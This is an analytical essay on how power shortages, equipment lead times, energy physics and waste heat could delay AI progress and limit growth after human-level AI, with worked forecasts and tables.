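Transformers change the voltage of electricity, and manufacturers build the largest ones to order. Horton, who worked on energy policy for the British government for eight years, reports that high-voltage transformers have recently taken five years or more to arrive. Large gas turbines now often take more than five years too, after orders rose by 70 percent in 2025.

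Manufacturers could build more factories, but those that went through the last boom will want firm orders first. US power companies added more than 200 gigawatts of plants between 2000 and 2005, and then the new demand disappeared. ABB, one of the biggest transformer makers, had to close factories and cut a tenth of the staff in its transformer business. An AI company that isn't sure of its revenue in 2031 may not want to place firm orders.

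The table combines these waits with estimates from Epoch AI's September 2025 article *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

| What a developer needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| tens of thousands of chips | about 6 months |
| a data center | 1 to 2 years |
| a data center of more than a gigawatt | 1 to 3 years |
| a very large power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |
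| a grid connection | about 5 years |
| a high-voltage transformer | 5 years or more |
| a large gas turbine | more than 5 years |

Epoch AI's estimate that a power plant takes two to three years to build was optimistic even in 2025, since large US plants had taken two to six years. Developers can no longer build a gas plant that quickly unless they already have a turbine.

The waits for turbines, transformers and grid connections overlap, so someone who orders all three on the same day waits five or six years, not the fifteen they add up to. A long wait doesn't have to slow growth if customers order early enough and the factories can keep up. In 2021 hardly anyone ordered transformers for the AI data centers of 2026, which is a large part of why transformers are scarce now. The IEA therefore expects the bottlenecks to hold back growth until 2030 and thinks demand could exceed its central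 projection afterwards.

### Reasons to expect a power limit

In October 2026, Goldman Sachs warned that energy bottlenecks would stall the AI race. Mills (2026), in *The AI race is hitting an energy wall*, quotes Goldman executive Jason Tofsky as saying, "Power is probably the forever bottleneck." Goldman counted 86 projects that developers had canceled or significantly delayed since January, 76 of them because of local opposition. Horton cites a similar Bloomberg finding that only a third of the 12 gigawatts of large US sites planned for 2026 were under construction.

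Goldman's own forecast is less gloomy than Tofsky's remark. The bank expects data centers to need 170 percent more power in 2030 than in 2025. If its 2025 figure is about the same as the IEA's, that means 1,300 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 30 percent more than the IEA projects. Goldman evidently still expects a great deal of growth, but with a bottleneck that makes the buildout slower and riskier for investors.

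*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the think tank CSIS, assumes that electricity limits American computing more than chips or data do. The evidence for that ranking is mixed. The IEA reports a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need, and expects it to last at least until the end of 2027. When chips and power are both scarce, adding more of one soon leaves computing limited by the other.

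The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder linked electric power to the singularity in a reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner's 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted that AI would outperform people at nearly every task by 2027 and that an intelligence explosion would follow. He expected the most advanced models to run on 10 gigawatts by 2028 and on 100 gigawatts by 2030, at a cost of a trillion dollars. He estimated that about 1,200 new gas wells could supply the 100-gigawatt cluster.

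Hossenfelder agreed that AI would soon outsmart people and begin to improve its own algorithms. In *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (Nautilus, 2024), she argued that a shortage of energy and data would prevent the explosion. A typical power plant supplies about one gigawatt, so even the 2028 cluster would need ten. She wrote that nobody can expand production of one advanced product without expanding production of all its parts, which takes construction, permits and people. She thought Aschenbrenner's robot workforce would take decades.

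She has been right about the hardware so far. The shortage of electrical transformers shows how one missing part can delay a whole project. Epoch AI and EPRI expect the largest training runs of 2030 to draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts, so Aschenbrenner's forecast of a 100-gigawatt cluster looks at least six times too large. His forecast of a 10-gigawatt cluster looks about two years early, since PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports an Epoch AI estimate that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts. OpenAI's Stargate project plans more than 9 gigawatts by 2029, but across several sites, and only 0.3 gigawatts of it was running in April 2026.

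But Hossenfelder's conclusion holds only if an intelligence explosion needs clusters that large. When METR estimated that AI had already sped up progress at Anthropic, the largest sites were far smaller than 10 gigawatts. Her argument is weak evidence against human-level AI by 2029, and she herself thought human-level AI was likely to come soon. It applies much better to the period afterwards, when growth would depend on factories and mines.

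### Reasons to expect power to keep up

Epoch AI has argued for several years that power is unlikely to stop AI's growth before 2030. Its 2024 study concluded that training computation could keep growing fourfold a year until then, though the largest training run would need more than 5 gigawatts. Ostrovsky thinks the United States will "probably" produce enough electricity.

Electricity makes up a small part of the cost of AI. An Nvidia H100 chip costs about $30,000 and draws 0.7 kilowatts. Chips account for about 40 percent of an AI data center's power, so running one takes about 1.75 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $6,100 over four years. If the price of electricity doubled, the chip and its power together would cost only 17 percent more. AI companies can therefore outbid almost any other customer for electricity and pay for expensive alternatives to grid power.

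Money helps less when the equipment hasn't been built yet. A company can buy another buyer's place in line for a turbine, which speeds up its own project but doesn't increase the total supply of turbines. Whether power keeps up therefore depends on how much each alternative can add.

On-site gas turbines are the quickest way to power a new data center. Elon Musk's xAI brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days by using gas turbines next to the building. The IEA expects such plants to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. That could be a third to a half of the 50 gigawatts projected for AI there. A site without a grid connection needs spare generators, so its owner has to install 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the computers use. Only about a fifth of the US projects had started clearing land or building by early 2026, and the projects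 compete for scarce turbines.

Solar panels and batteries can be manufactured much faster. The white paper *Offgrid AI* proposes private networks of them that would let developers build in under two years. Horton accepts this for data centers of about 100 megawatts but not for gigawatt sites, which need high-voltage transformers whatever produces the electricity. Batteries also run down after a few hours, so long cloudy periods would require gas or grid power.

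Developers could spread a training run over many smaller sites. Epoch AI worked through an example with 10 gigawatts spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, and Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses. Spreading the run out means it can use more power than any single plant can supply. The largest plant in the United States produces about 7 gigawatts. The transformer problem would remain, since each site in Epoch AI's example would still average more than 800 megawatts.

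Flexible demand has the greatest potential in the near term. A grid has to meet the highest demand of the year, so much of its capacity is idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky writes that the US grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts if data centers partly shut down at peak times, giving up 0.25 percent of their yearly electricity, or the equivalent of 22 hours at full power. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Duke University report that estimates the room for flexible data centers at roughly 100 gigawatts, with no new power plants or lines. Either amount would cover the 50 gigawatts projected for 2030. Ostrovsky adds that if this were easy, data centers would already be doing it. The grid can also provide this gain only once, and it would cover no more than about a fifth of 500 gigawatts.

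Companies can also build data centers abroad. The Persian Gulf has money and fuel, but Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that the war in Iran could slow construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. In China, people in the AI industry treat electricity as a "solved problem", according to Rui Ma, a technology analyst quoted by Fortune (2025). Chinese power is of little use to American companies, but a forecast of when anyone will build human-level AI must also account for Chinese developers.

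The power shortage has not yet visibly slowed the overall growth of AI computing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The power capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Sales are imperfect evidence because chips can sit in warehouses waiting for power, but companies would be unlikely to keep buying at this rate if they could not power most of them. Until about 2030, power seems more likely to delay projects than to cap growth. The case for this is much weaker for 2035, because on-site gas and spare grid capacity add tens of gigawatts, while Horton's trend would need hundreds.

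### Turning a power limit into a delay

Scarce power slows computing, but not by the full amount, because chips keep getting more efficient. For training runs, Epoch AI and EPRI also count how long each run lasts:

growth in computation = growth in power × growth in efficiency × growth in length of run

Training computation has grown by 4 to 5 times a year. The power used by the largest runs has grown 2.2 times a year, and the efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by 40 percent a year. That is a bit faster than the rate Koomey found for computers after 2000. Together, power and efficiency account for growth of 3.1 times a year, and longer runs account for the rest. Many runs now take more than 100 days, and companies don't want to wait much longer for a new model. If runs stopped getting longer, power would have to grow 3.2 times a year to keep computation growing 4.5 times a year.

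What matters for AI progress is effective compute, which also counts better algorithms. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient every year and a forecaster expects some milestone after a millionfold gain in effective compute. The wait is then

years = log(1,000,000) ÷ log(growth in computation × 3)

If computation grows 4.5 times a year, effective compute grows 13.5 times a year and the wait is 5.3 years. If growth in computation falls to 1.7 times a year, effective compute grows 5.1 times a year and the wait is 8.5 years. The table shows these figures for different rates of growth in power, assuming that efficiency improves by 40 percent a year and the length of runs doesn't change.

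| Yearly growth in power | Computation | Effective compute | Years to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times | 4.5 times | 13.5 times | 5.3 |
| 2.2 times | 3.1 times | 9.2 times | 6.2 |
| 1.6 times | 2.2 times | 6.7 times | 7.3 |
| 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 5.1 times | 8.5 |
| none | 1.4 times | 4.2 times | 9.6 |

The third row is roughly the pace of Horton's projection, and the fourth is close to the IEA's 25 percent a year for AI data centers. Even if no more power were connected, the millionfold gain would take 9.6 years, less than twice as long as at the fastest rate.

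This result depends on algorithms improving at the same rate even if computing grows more slowly, which is doubtful because experiments need chips too. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, the wait at 1.7 times would be 15 years. But AI may speed up the search for better algorithms.

| Algorithms improve | Wait at 4.5 times | Wait at 1.7 times | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| more slowly when computing slows | 5.3 years | 15.0 years | 9.7 years |
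| three times a year regardless | 5.3 years | 8.5 years | 3.2 years |
| twice as fast (nine times a year) | 3.7 years | 5.1 years | 1.3 years |

In the last row, faster algorithms make up for the whole power shortage, and the milestone arrives in slightly less than the original 5.3 years. The same shortage can therefore delay the milestone by one year or ten. The length of the delay depends more on whether AI research needs more chips or more thinking, a question that also divides Ege Erdil and the AI Futures Project, than on any forecast of power capacity.

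A company short of power could also train its models with the power it now uses to serve customers. Epoch AI and EPRI estimate that AI uses about equal amounts of power for training, experiments and serving customers, so this would double the company's training power. In the case where effective compute grows 5.1-fold a year, that one doubling would save about five months, but the company would lose most of its revenue.

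### Published estimates of the delay

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated how much a slowdown in computing growth would delay increases in METR's time horizons, the length of tasks that AI can complete. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on effective compute, and that improving algorithms requires experiments, which need computing. When computing grows as fast as it has, the growth rate of algorithms soon settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of computing. Both computing and the time horizon grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so their growth rates must be proportional, and halving one halves the other.

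To check part of this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family's developer used the same algorithms for every size. A straight line on logarithmic scales explained about 91 percent of the variation in time horizons within each family and benchmark, or 95 percent after a correction for how well each model's size matched its training data. They don't consider this decisive, because they tested only two families and the largest models fell slightly below the line.

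They then applied OpenAI's own projection of its spending on computing, in which growth slows after about 2028. Under this projection, AI that succeeds half the time at tasks taking a person a month arrives in 2033, rather than 2029 if the old trend continues. At an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown begins. If each increase in computing also brings a smaller gain than the last, the delay for even a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

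The dates are probably too late. Whitfill and colleagues extended a trend in which the time horizon doubled every seven months, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project now use a doubling time of four to four and a half months. The delay also comes from a spending plan rather than a power shortage, though leaving chips unused in a delayed data center has the same effect as not buying them.

The more important limitation is that the model rules out an explosion driven by software alone. It assumes that only computing limits algorithmic research, so adding AI researchers can't speed that research up. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving growth in computing then reduces growth in the time horizon by 45 percent instead of 50. But that version assumes that the number of researchers grows by 60 percent a year, as OpenAI's staff has, and AI could make it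 grow much faster. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough note, concludes that there is a good chance computing won't hold such an explosion back. METR's report on Anthropic fits that conclusion better than it fits a model in which only computing limits research.

The model of Whitfill and colleagues also implies that algorithms have improved by a factor of about 3.5 a year, close to the threefold rate in the example above. The 95 percent interval runs from about 2 to 37.

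Epoch AI's article on lead times considers the delay from the investors' perspective. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, growing 2.2 times a year, a rate that would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. But each tenfold increase in size adds about a year to the time from planning a project to using it, because as projects grow, they need new data centers, then new power plants, then new chip factories. Epoch AI therefore moved its projection for the trillion-dollar cluster to around 2035.

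Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so longer construction times alone would add less than two years. Most of the five-year delay must come from investors waiting to see how each expansion pays off before they fund the next. So far they have been less cautious than that. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, in November 2026 Anthropic's spending on computing was growing by a factor of 4 a year and OpenAI's by a factor of 3, both faster than the factor of 2.2 in the original trend. The predicted slowdown may still come, but it had not started 14 months after Epoch AI described it as likely "soon".

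The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model already accounts for slower growth in computing and for the computing that experiments need. Adding a further delay for power to its dates risks counting the same shortage twice.

### Why the nearest dates hardly move

A shortage can affect a forecast only after it begins. Most of the computing power that companies will use in 2027 and 2028 will come from sites they have already planned, and largely from chips and connections they have already ordered. The remaining risk is that the sites open late. In the example above, if all new computing power arrived six months late while algorithms improved on schedule, a milestone would slip by about three and a half months. That could push a forecast from late 2027 into 2028, but it is much less than the three-year shift in the AI Futures Project's forecasts in 2026 alone.

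Leading AI companies can also grow faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing, since Epoch AI finds that they still use only part of it. A company that starts with 10 percent of the total and grows fourfold a year while the total grows 2.5 times would reach 50 percent in about three and a half years. If it started now, it could outgrow the industry until 2030 and would then have to slow to the industry's pace. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, expects the slowdown a little earlier. It estimates that the computing in the largest training systems has grown about 160-fold in four years and argues that this growth cannot continue past 2028.

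The next table assumes that computation grows by a factor of 4.5 a year until 2030 and by a factor of 1.7 a year after that. The first column shows the date a forecaster would have given without the limit.

| Date without a power limit | Algorithms improve regardless | Algorithms slow down too |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2028 | 2028 |
| 2032 | 2033 | 2036 |
| 2035 | 2038 | 2044 |
| 2040 | 2046 | 2058 |

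Each year that a forecast extends beyond 2030 becomes 1.6 years if algorithms keep improving and 2.8 years if they don't. The AI Futures Project's current forecast of 2027 is unaffected because it falls before 2030. Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation probably already includes much of the delay, because he expects computing to be the bottleneck.

The power limit also widens the spread of a forecast more than it moves the median. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 60 percent chance before 2030 and a 90 percent chance by 2035. With the power limit and steady algorithmic progress, the median stays the same, but the date for 90 percent moves to 2038. If that progress also slows, it moves to 2044. Companies that fail to build human-level AI during the present burst of growth could face a much longer wait, because each further gain in the 2030s would depend on power plants whose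 construction must begin now.

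## Energy limits on growth after human-level AI

If human-level AI arrives before about 2030, a power shortage is unlikely to have delayed it. But the growth Kurzweil expects afterwards needs far more energy. His date of 2045 assumes that the computers people buy in a single year will perform 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times the capacity of all human brains combined. His calculation leaves out the electricity needed to run those computers.

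### The power behind 10³⁵ calculations per second

Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, estimates that AI hardware now performs about 10¹² operations per joule in sustained use. Chips reach ten times that or more at their peak, but real workloads lose the difference to moving data, cooling and idle time. At 10¹² operations per joule, Kurzweil's machines would need

10³⁵ ÷ 10¹² = 10²³ watts.

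This is 5 billion times the roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts of energy humanity uses in all forms, and almost 600,000 times the 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that reach the Earth. A planet giving off that much heat would have a surface at about 7,700 kelvin, hotter than the surface of the Sun. At the pace Kurzweil assumed, machines from earlier years would add at least another 30 percent to the energy use.

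If chip efficiency keeps improving by 40 percent a year, it will rise about 600-fold in the 19 years to 2045. The power needed would still be 1.7 × 10²⁰ watts, a thousand times the power of the sunlight reaching the Earth. This pace of improvement isn't certain. By Sharma's figures, Nvidia's 2026 Rubin chip performs fewer 4-bit operations per joule at its peak than its 2024 Blackwell chip, because it draws about twice the power, although whole racks of Rubin chips waste less energy on moving data.

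Suppose instead that engineers reach the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit can release, and that each calculation erases a single bit. At room temperature the power is then

10³⁵ × 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ = 2.9 × 10¹⁴ watts,

which is still 14 times what the world uses. One bit per calculation is also too generous. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes about ten, which is the low end of Takahashi's range. That raises the power to 2.9 × 10¹⁵ watts, more than 140 times world use.

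*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls limits of this kind "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware". If chips improved by 40 percent a year, they would reach the limit around 2078.

Kurzweil has lowered the gain he expects over the computing capacity of all human brains (10²⁶ cps), from a billion times to many millions of times, and recently to at least a thousand times. The next table gives the power each gain would require, in watts.

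| Gain | Today's chips | Chips 600 times better | Landauer limit, ten bits | Landauer limit, one bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thousandfold | 10¹⁷ | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁸ |
| millionfold | 10²⁰ | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹¹ |
| billionfold | 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 2.9 × 10¹⁵ | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ |

At the Landauer limit, a millionfold gain would take between 1 and 15 percent of today's world energy use, so it is physically possible. But with the chips likely to be available in 2045, it would take all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even a thousandfold gain with those chips would take about eight times today's world energy use.

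### Reversible computing, colder hardware and space

Kurzweil's original figure could still survive if computers stopped erasing bits, ran colder or left the Earth.

Kurzweil's answer to the energy limit is reversible computing. Running 10³⁵ calculations per second on a tenth of today's world energy would leave only 2 × 10⁻²³ joules for each calculation, 50 billion times less than now and about 1/140 of the Landauer limit for one bit. The physicist Charles Bennett showed that reversible operations can release arbitrarily little heat, but *Information Physics of Intelligence* (2025) notes that these operations need more time and space.

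Cold computers save energy only where the surroundings are already cold. The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so erasing a bit at 30 kelvin releases a tenth of the heat it does at 300. But a refrigerator that pumps heat from 30 kelvin into a room at 300 uses at least nine joules for every joule it removes, which cancels the saving. For this reason, *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) includes both temperature and the energy used for cooling in its limit on computation.

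The Sun gives off about 2 billion times the energy that reaches the Earth, but computers in space would be hard to cool, even though space is cold. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, point out that a vacuum insulates very well, so a data center in orbit can cool itself only by radiation. A flat radiator at 300 kelvin gives off about 920 watts per square meter from its two sides, so each gigawatt of heat needs a little over a square kilometer of radiator. Running 10³⁵ cps at one bit per calculation would take 312,000 square kilometers of radiators, about the area of Poland.

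Cooling the computers to 30 kelvin would require radiators 1,000 times larger. The computers would use a tenth of the energy, but each square meter of radiator would emit 10,000 times less heat.

### How much room is left on Earth

Sharma converts energy into brain-equivalents by multiplying the power available for AI by chip efficiency and dividing by 10¹⁶ operations per second, which is also Kurzweil's figure for one brain. All the world's energy would run about 2 billion brain-equivalents, a quarter of the human population, and 1% of that energy would run 20 million. The true numbers could be ten times higher or lower because nobody knows how much computing a brain does.

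Sharma concludes that physical capacity is not the constraint, since data centers used only 0.24 percent of the world's energy in 2024. That is true today, but their energy use could grow only about 400-fold before it equaled the world's current total. With more efficient chips that performed 10¹⁴ operations per joule, 5 percent of today's energy could run ten billion brain-equivalents, one for each person in a slightly larger population. Sharma considers this efficiency possible by 2035, but reaching it would take a hundredfold improvement in nine years, and improving by 40 percent a year would give only about a twentyfold gain.

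Forethought, in what it calls a rough research note, estimated how far each source of growth could go.

| Source of growth | Room left | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| chips of the present kind | 200-fold | an estimate by Epoch AI |
| chips at the Landauer limit | about 3 million-fold | from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule |
| AI's share of electricity | 100-fold | from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30% |
| solar power on Earth | 3,000-fold | compared with all energy people now capture |
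| solar power in space | a further billionfold | the Sun's whole output |
| algorithms | about a trillionfold | comparison with human learning |

Increasing AI's share of electricity and expanding solar power on Earth could together raise the energy available to AI 300,000-fold, or about five orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Expanding into space would add nine more orders of magnitude.

The estimate for Earth looks about one order of magnitude too high. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI capacity was about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which is already 0.8 percent of average electricity generation, so the share can grow only 12- to 36-fold. A 3,000-fold increase in energy would also require capturing a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet, including what falls on oceans and clouds. The physicist Damon Binder estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power*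 (2026) that covering all land with realistic solar panels would supply about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, some 330 times what people use now.

Kurzweil's 10³⁵ cps would therefore fit on Earth only with chips at the physical limit and panels on about half of all land.

### How energy payback limits the speed of growth

Building a solar panel takes energy, and the panel then needs time to produce that much, its energy payback time. Binder, who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, uses this to cap the growth of an economy in which machines do all the work. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day, it pays for itself in ten days. Even if every joule it produces goes into making more panels, the stock can't grow faster than a tenth per day:

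growth rate ≤ 1 ÷ payback time

With continuous growth, the doubling time is at least 0.69 times the payback time, which in this example is a week.

Binder calculated payback times from US government tables of what each industry buys from the others. Solar power built with today's methods takes 1.6 years to pay back everything that goes into it, far longer than steel mills or chip factories take.

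| Energy source | Payback time | Fastest growth | Fastest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| today's mix, whole economy | about a month for power plants | 1.15 a year | 7 months |
| today's solar, panels alone | 1.6 years | 0.64 a year | 13 months |
| today's solar, whole economy | 1.6 years | 0.48 a year | 17 months |
| minimal solar, energy sector alone | 2 to 12 days | 11 to 27 a year | 9 to 23 days |

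The minimal solar panel design is a thin plastic film that lasts one year instead of 25. Most of a present-day panel's mass helps it survive decades outdoors, which is unnecessary if the economy doubles every few weeks. A system that produces the power, stores it and carries it 1,000 kilometers would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. Binder then added the energy needed to build the factories and the time that materials spend in them, which lengthened the doubling time to 16 days. The panels depend on perovskites, materials that manufacturers don't yet use on a large scale. Known reserves of iodine and cesium would run out at about 100 terawatts, five times today's energy use, though seawater contains more iodine and other designs might avoid cesium.

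If solar output doubled every 16 days from today's level, panels would cover all the world's land in under eight months. Land therefore limits the eventual size of a solar-powered economy, even if a short payback time lets it grow quickly.

Other inputs would limit growth too. When Binder made energy free in the model of today's economy, the fastest growth rate rose only from 1.15 to 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel then became the constraint. Growth would also start slowly. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects electricity generation to take about four years to double after human-level AI arrives, and another two to double again, because it is already a large part of the economy and needs a lot of capital to expand.

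These figures give a generous estimate of how much computing the energy supply would allow by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity. The estimate assumes that human-level AI arrives in 2029 and that electricity generation doubles by 2033, again by 2035, and then every 17 months. By 2045, generation would be about 490 times its 2025 level, or 1.8 × 10¹⁵ watts, with solar panels on about 30 percent of all land. If AI chips were 600 times as efficient as today's and received 30 percent of the electricity, they would perform 3 × 10²⁹ operations per second, about 3,000 times the capacity of all human brains. That would be enough for a thousandfold gain, but a millionfold gain would need about 300 times as much. Covering the rest of the land with panels would only slightly more than triple the total.

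An industrial explosion would happen only if people wanted it. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show such an explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". The comment is fair because the model leaves out landowners, permits and voters. Binder doubts that these obstacles would hold everywhere, since any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than the rest.

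A minimum payback time also rules out lasting hyperbolic growth, for the same reason that factory construction did in Yudkowsky's forecast. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth from a feedback loop can reach infinity at a finite date only if the loop's "generation time", the time it takes to go around once, shrinks rapidly toward zero.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the planet can lose only by radiating it into space. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculated when this heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100 °C. A body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so they could work out how much extra energy a planet that hot would give off. Human energy use would have to grow about 22,000-fold, or e¹⁰, to match it. At a growth rate of r a year, that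 takes

t ≈ 10 ÷ r

years. Growth of 1 percent a year leaves 1,000 years, while 15 percent leaves only 67.

The 15 percent is their figure for recent growth in AI's electricity use. They apply it to all the energy the world uses, although they say AI used only 1.5 percent of electricity in 2024. If AI's consumption alone grew at that rate, it would take about 106 years to reach the same point.

Nachtrieb and Smith's assumption of constant growth is harder to defend. World energy use grew by 2.1 percent a year from 1964 to 2024, and there is no reason to expect seven times that rate for 67 years. They list several things that could slow AI down, including expensive electricity, more efficient chips and a shortage of training text. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) made a similar calculation for any planet with a growing technological species, and they also caution that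 a constant rate may not be tenable. Like von Foerster's population equation, Nachtrieb and Smith's calculation is better evidence that a trend must end than that the disaster will happen.

Growth after human-level AI might be much faster than 15 percent. The table uses Balbi and Lingam's model of the planet's heat balance and adds the growth rates Binder considers possible. It assumes the energy comes from nuclear or fossil fuels and leaves out greenhouse gases. Serious harm comes long before the oceans boil. Balbi and Lingam cite evidence that rapid warming of 6 °C could cause global biodiversity to collapse, and at about 42 °C the planet would start losing its water.

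| Warming | Energy use compared with today | At 2% a year | At 15% a year | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 510 times | 312 years | 42 years | 18 years | 9 years |
| 42 °C | 4,300 times | 418 years | 56 years | 24 years | 12 years |
| 85 °C (boiling) | 10,800 times | 464 years | 62 years | 27 years | 13 years |

Waste heat now adds 0.04 watts per square meter, compared with 2.7 from greenhouse gases. At historical growth rates it would stay a minor problem for a long time, but if the economy doubled every year or two, it would become a serious one within two decades. So waste heat can't delay human-level AI, but it could stop an industrial explosion on Earth soon after it began.

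Solar power mostly redirects heat that was arriving anyway, but dark panels also absorb light that the ground would have reflected. Zhu and Zhu consider solar power safe in this respect on the grounds that it only redirects heat. In Balbi and Lingam's model, perfect panels would add at most 30 percent as much heat as the power they produce. Panels that turn a fifth of the light into electricity need five times the area, so on ground of average brightness each joule of electricity could add up to 1.5 joules of heat. A nuclear or gas plant that turns 40 percent of its heat into electricity releases 2.5 joules of heat for each joule of electricity. Solar power is still better, but covering much of the planet with panels would still do some harm.

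### More intelligence from the same energy

These limits apply to operations per second, but better algorithms can get more intelligence out of each operation. Forethought estimates that algorithms could still become about 12 orders of magnitude more efficient, a larger gain than chips and energy on Earth could provide together. A person uses about 10²⁴ operations for a lifetime of learning. Forethought expected GPT-6, a future model, to need 10²⁹ for its training, so if its operations were as useful as a brain's, matching human learning would save five orders of magnitude. Better teaching than people get and better designs than evolution found might save another 4 to 10, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

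Five orders of magnitude now looks too high for the first part of the estimate, the saving from matching human learning. Sharma puts the largest training runs of 2026 at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If human-level AI needs no more than that, the saving is only 2.5 orders of magnitude, and the midpoint of the whole estimate falls to 9.5. The rest of the estimate depends on a judgment about how inefficiently people learn, which is very hard to check.

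Even the lower figure would greatly reduce the energy needed in Kurzweil's calculation. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient every year, they will improve about a billionfold by 2045. Suppose today's software already gets about as much out of each operation as a brain does, and the whole gain applies to running an AI as well as to training it. Machines could then do the work of 10³⁵ cps with 10²⁶ cps. On chips 600 times as energy-efficient as today's, that would take about 170 gigawatts, one and a half times what the IEA expects all data centers to use in 2030. But a billionfold gain would use up nearly all of the 9.5 orders of magnitude, and progress usually slows well before a limit.

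Jafari and colleagues offer a proof that seems to rule out this escape. They show that with a capped power supply, capability can't become infinite at a finite date. Their inequality is

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × φ

where I is capability, φ is a ceiling set by power and cooling, and Φ(I) describes how much a more capable system gets out of each unit of computation. The proof works if Φ grows no faster than I itself, which makes growth exponential at most. If Φ grows even slightly faster, say as I^1.1, a fixed power supply no longer prevents a runaway. A software explosion is exactly this case, so the theorem can't settle whether one is possible.

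The forum post *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* draws a stronger conclusion from the Landauer limit and the assumption that intelligence rises more slowly than computing. Its author expects progress to break down before a singularity. Commenters replied that a curve that levels off far above the human level would still be a singularity for the people below it. One added that a 20-year-old's brain has used only about three megawatt-hours in its life, so energy can't be what prevents a brilliant mind. The author answered that evolution had already spent the energy to develop much of the brain's design. That is true, but it affects the energy needed to find a design, not the energy needed to run it.

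Ord makes a better objection to relying on algorithms. Models of a software explosion usually measure efficiency, or the amount of machine labor, rather than intelligence. Ord suspects that even unlimited effective compute might not help current systems with work whose results a computer can't check. If so, AI could have a billion times humanity's effective computing power and still be no better than people at some kinds of work.
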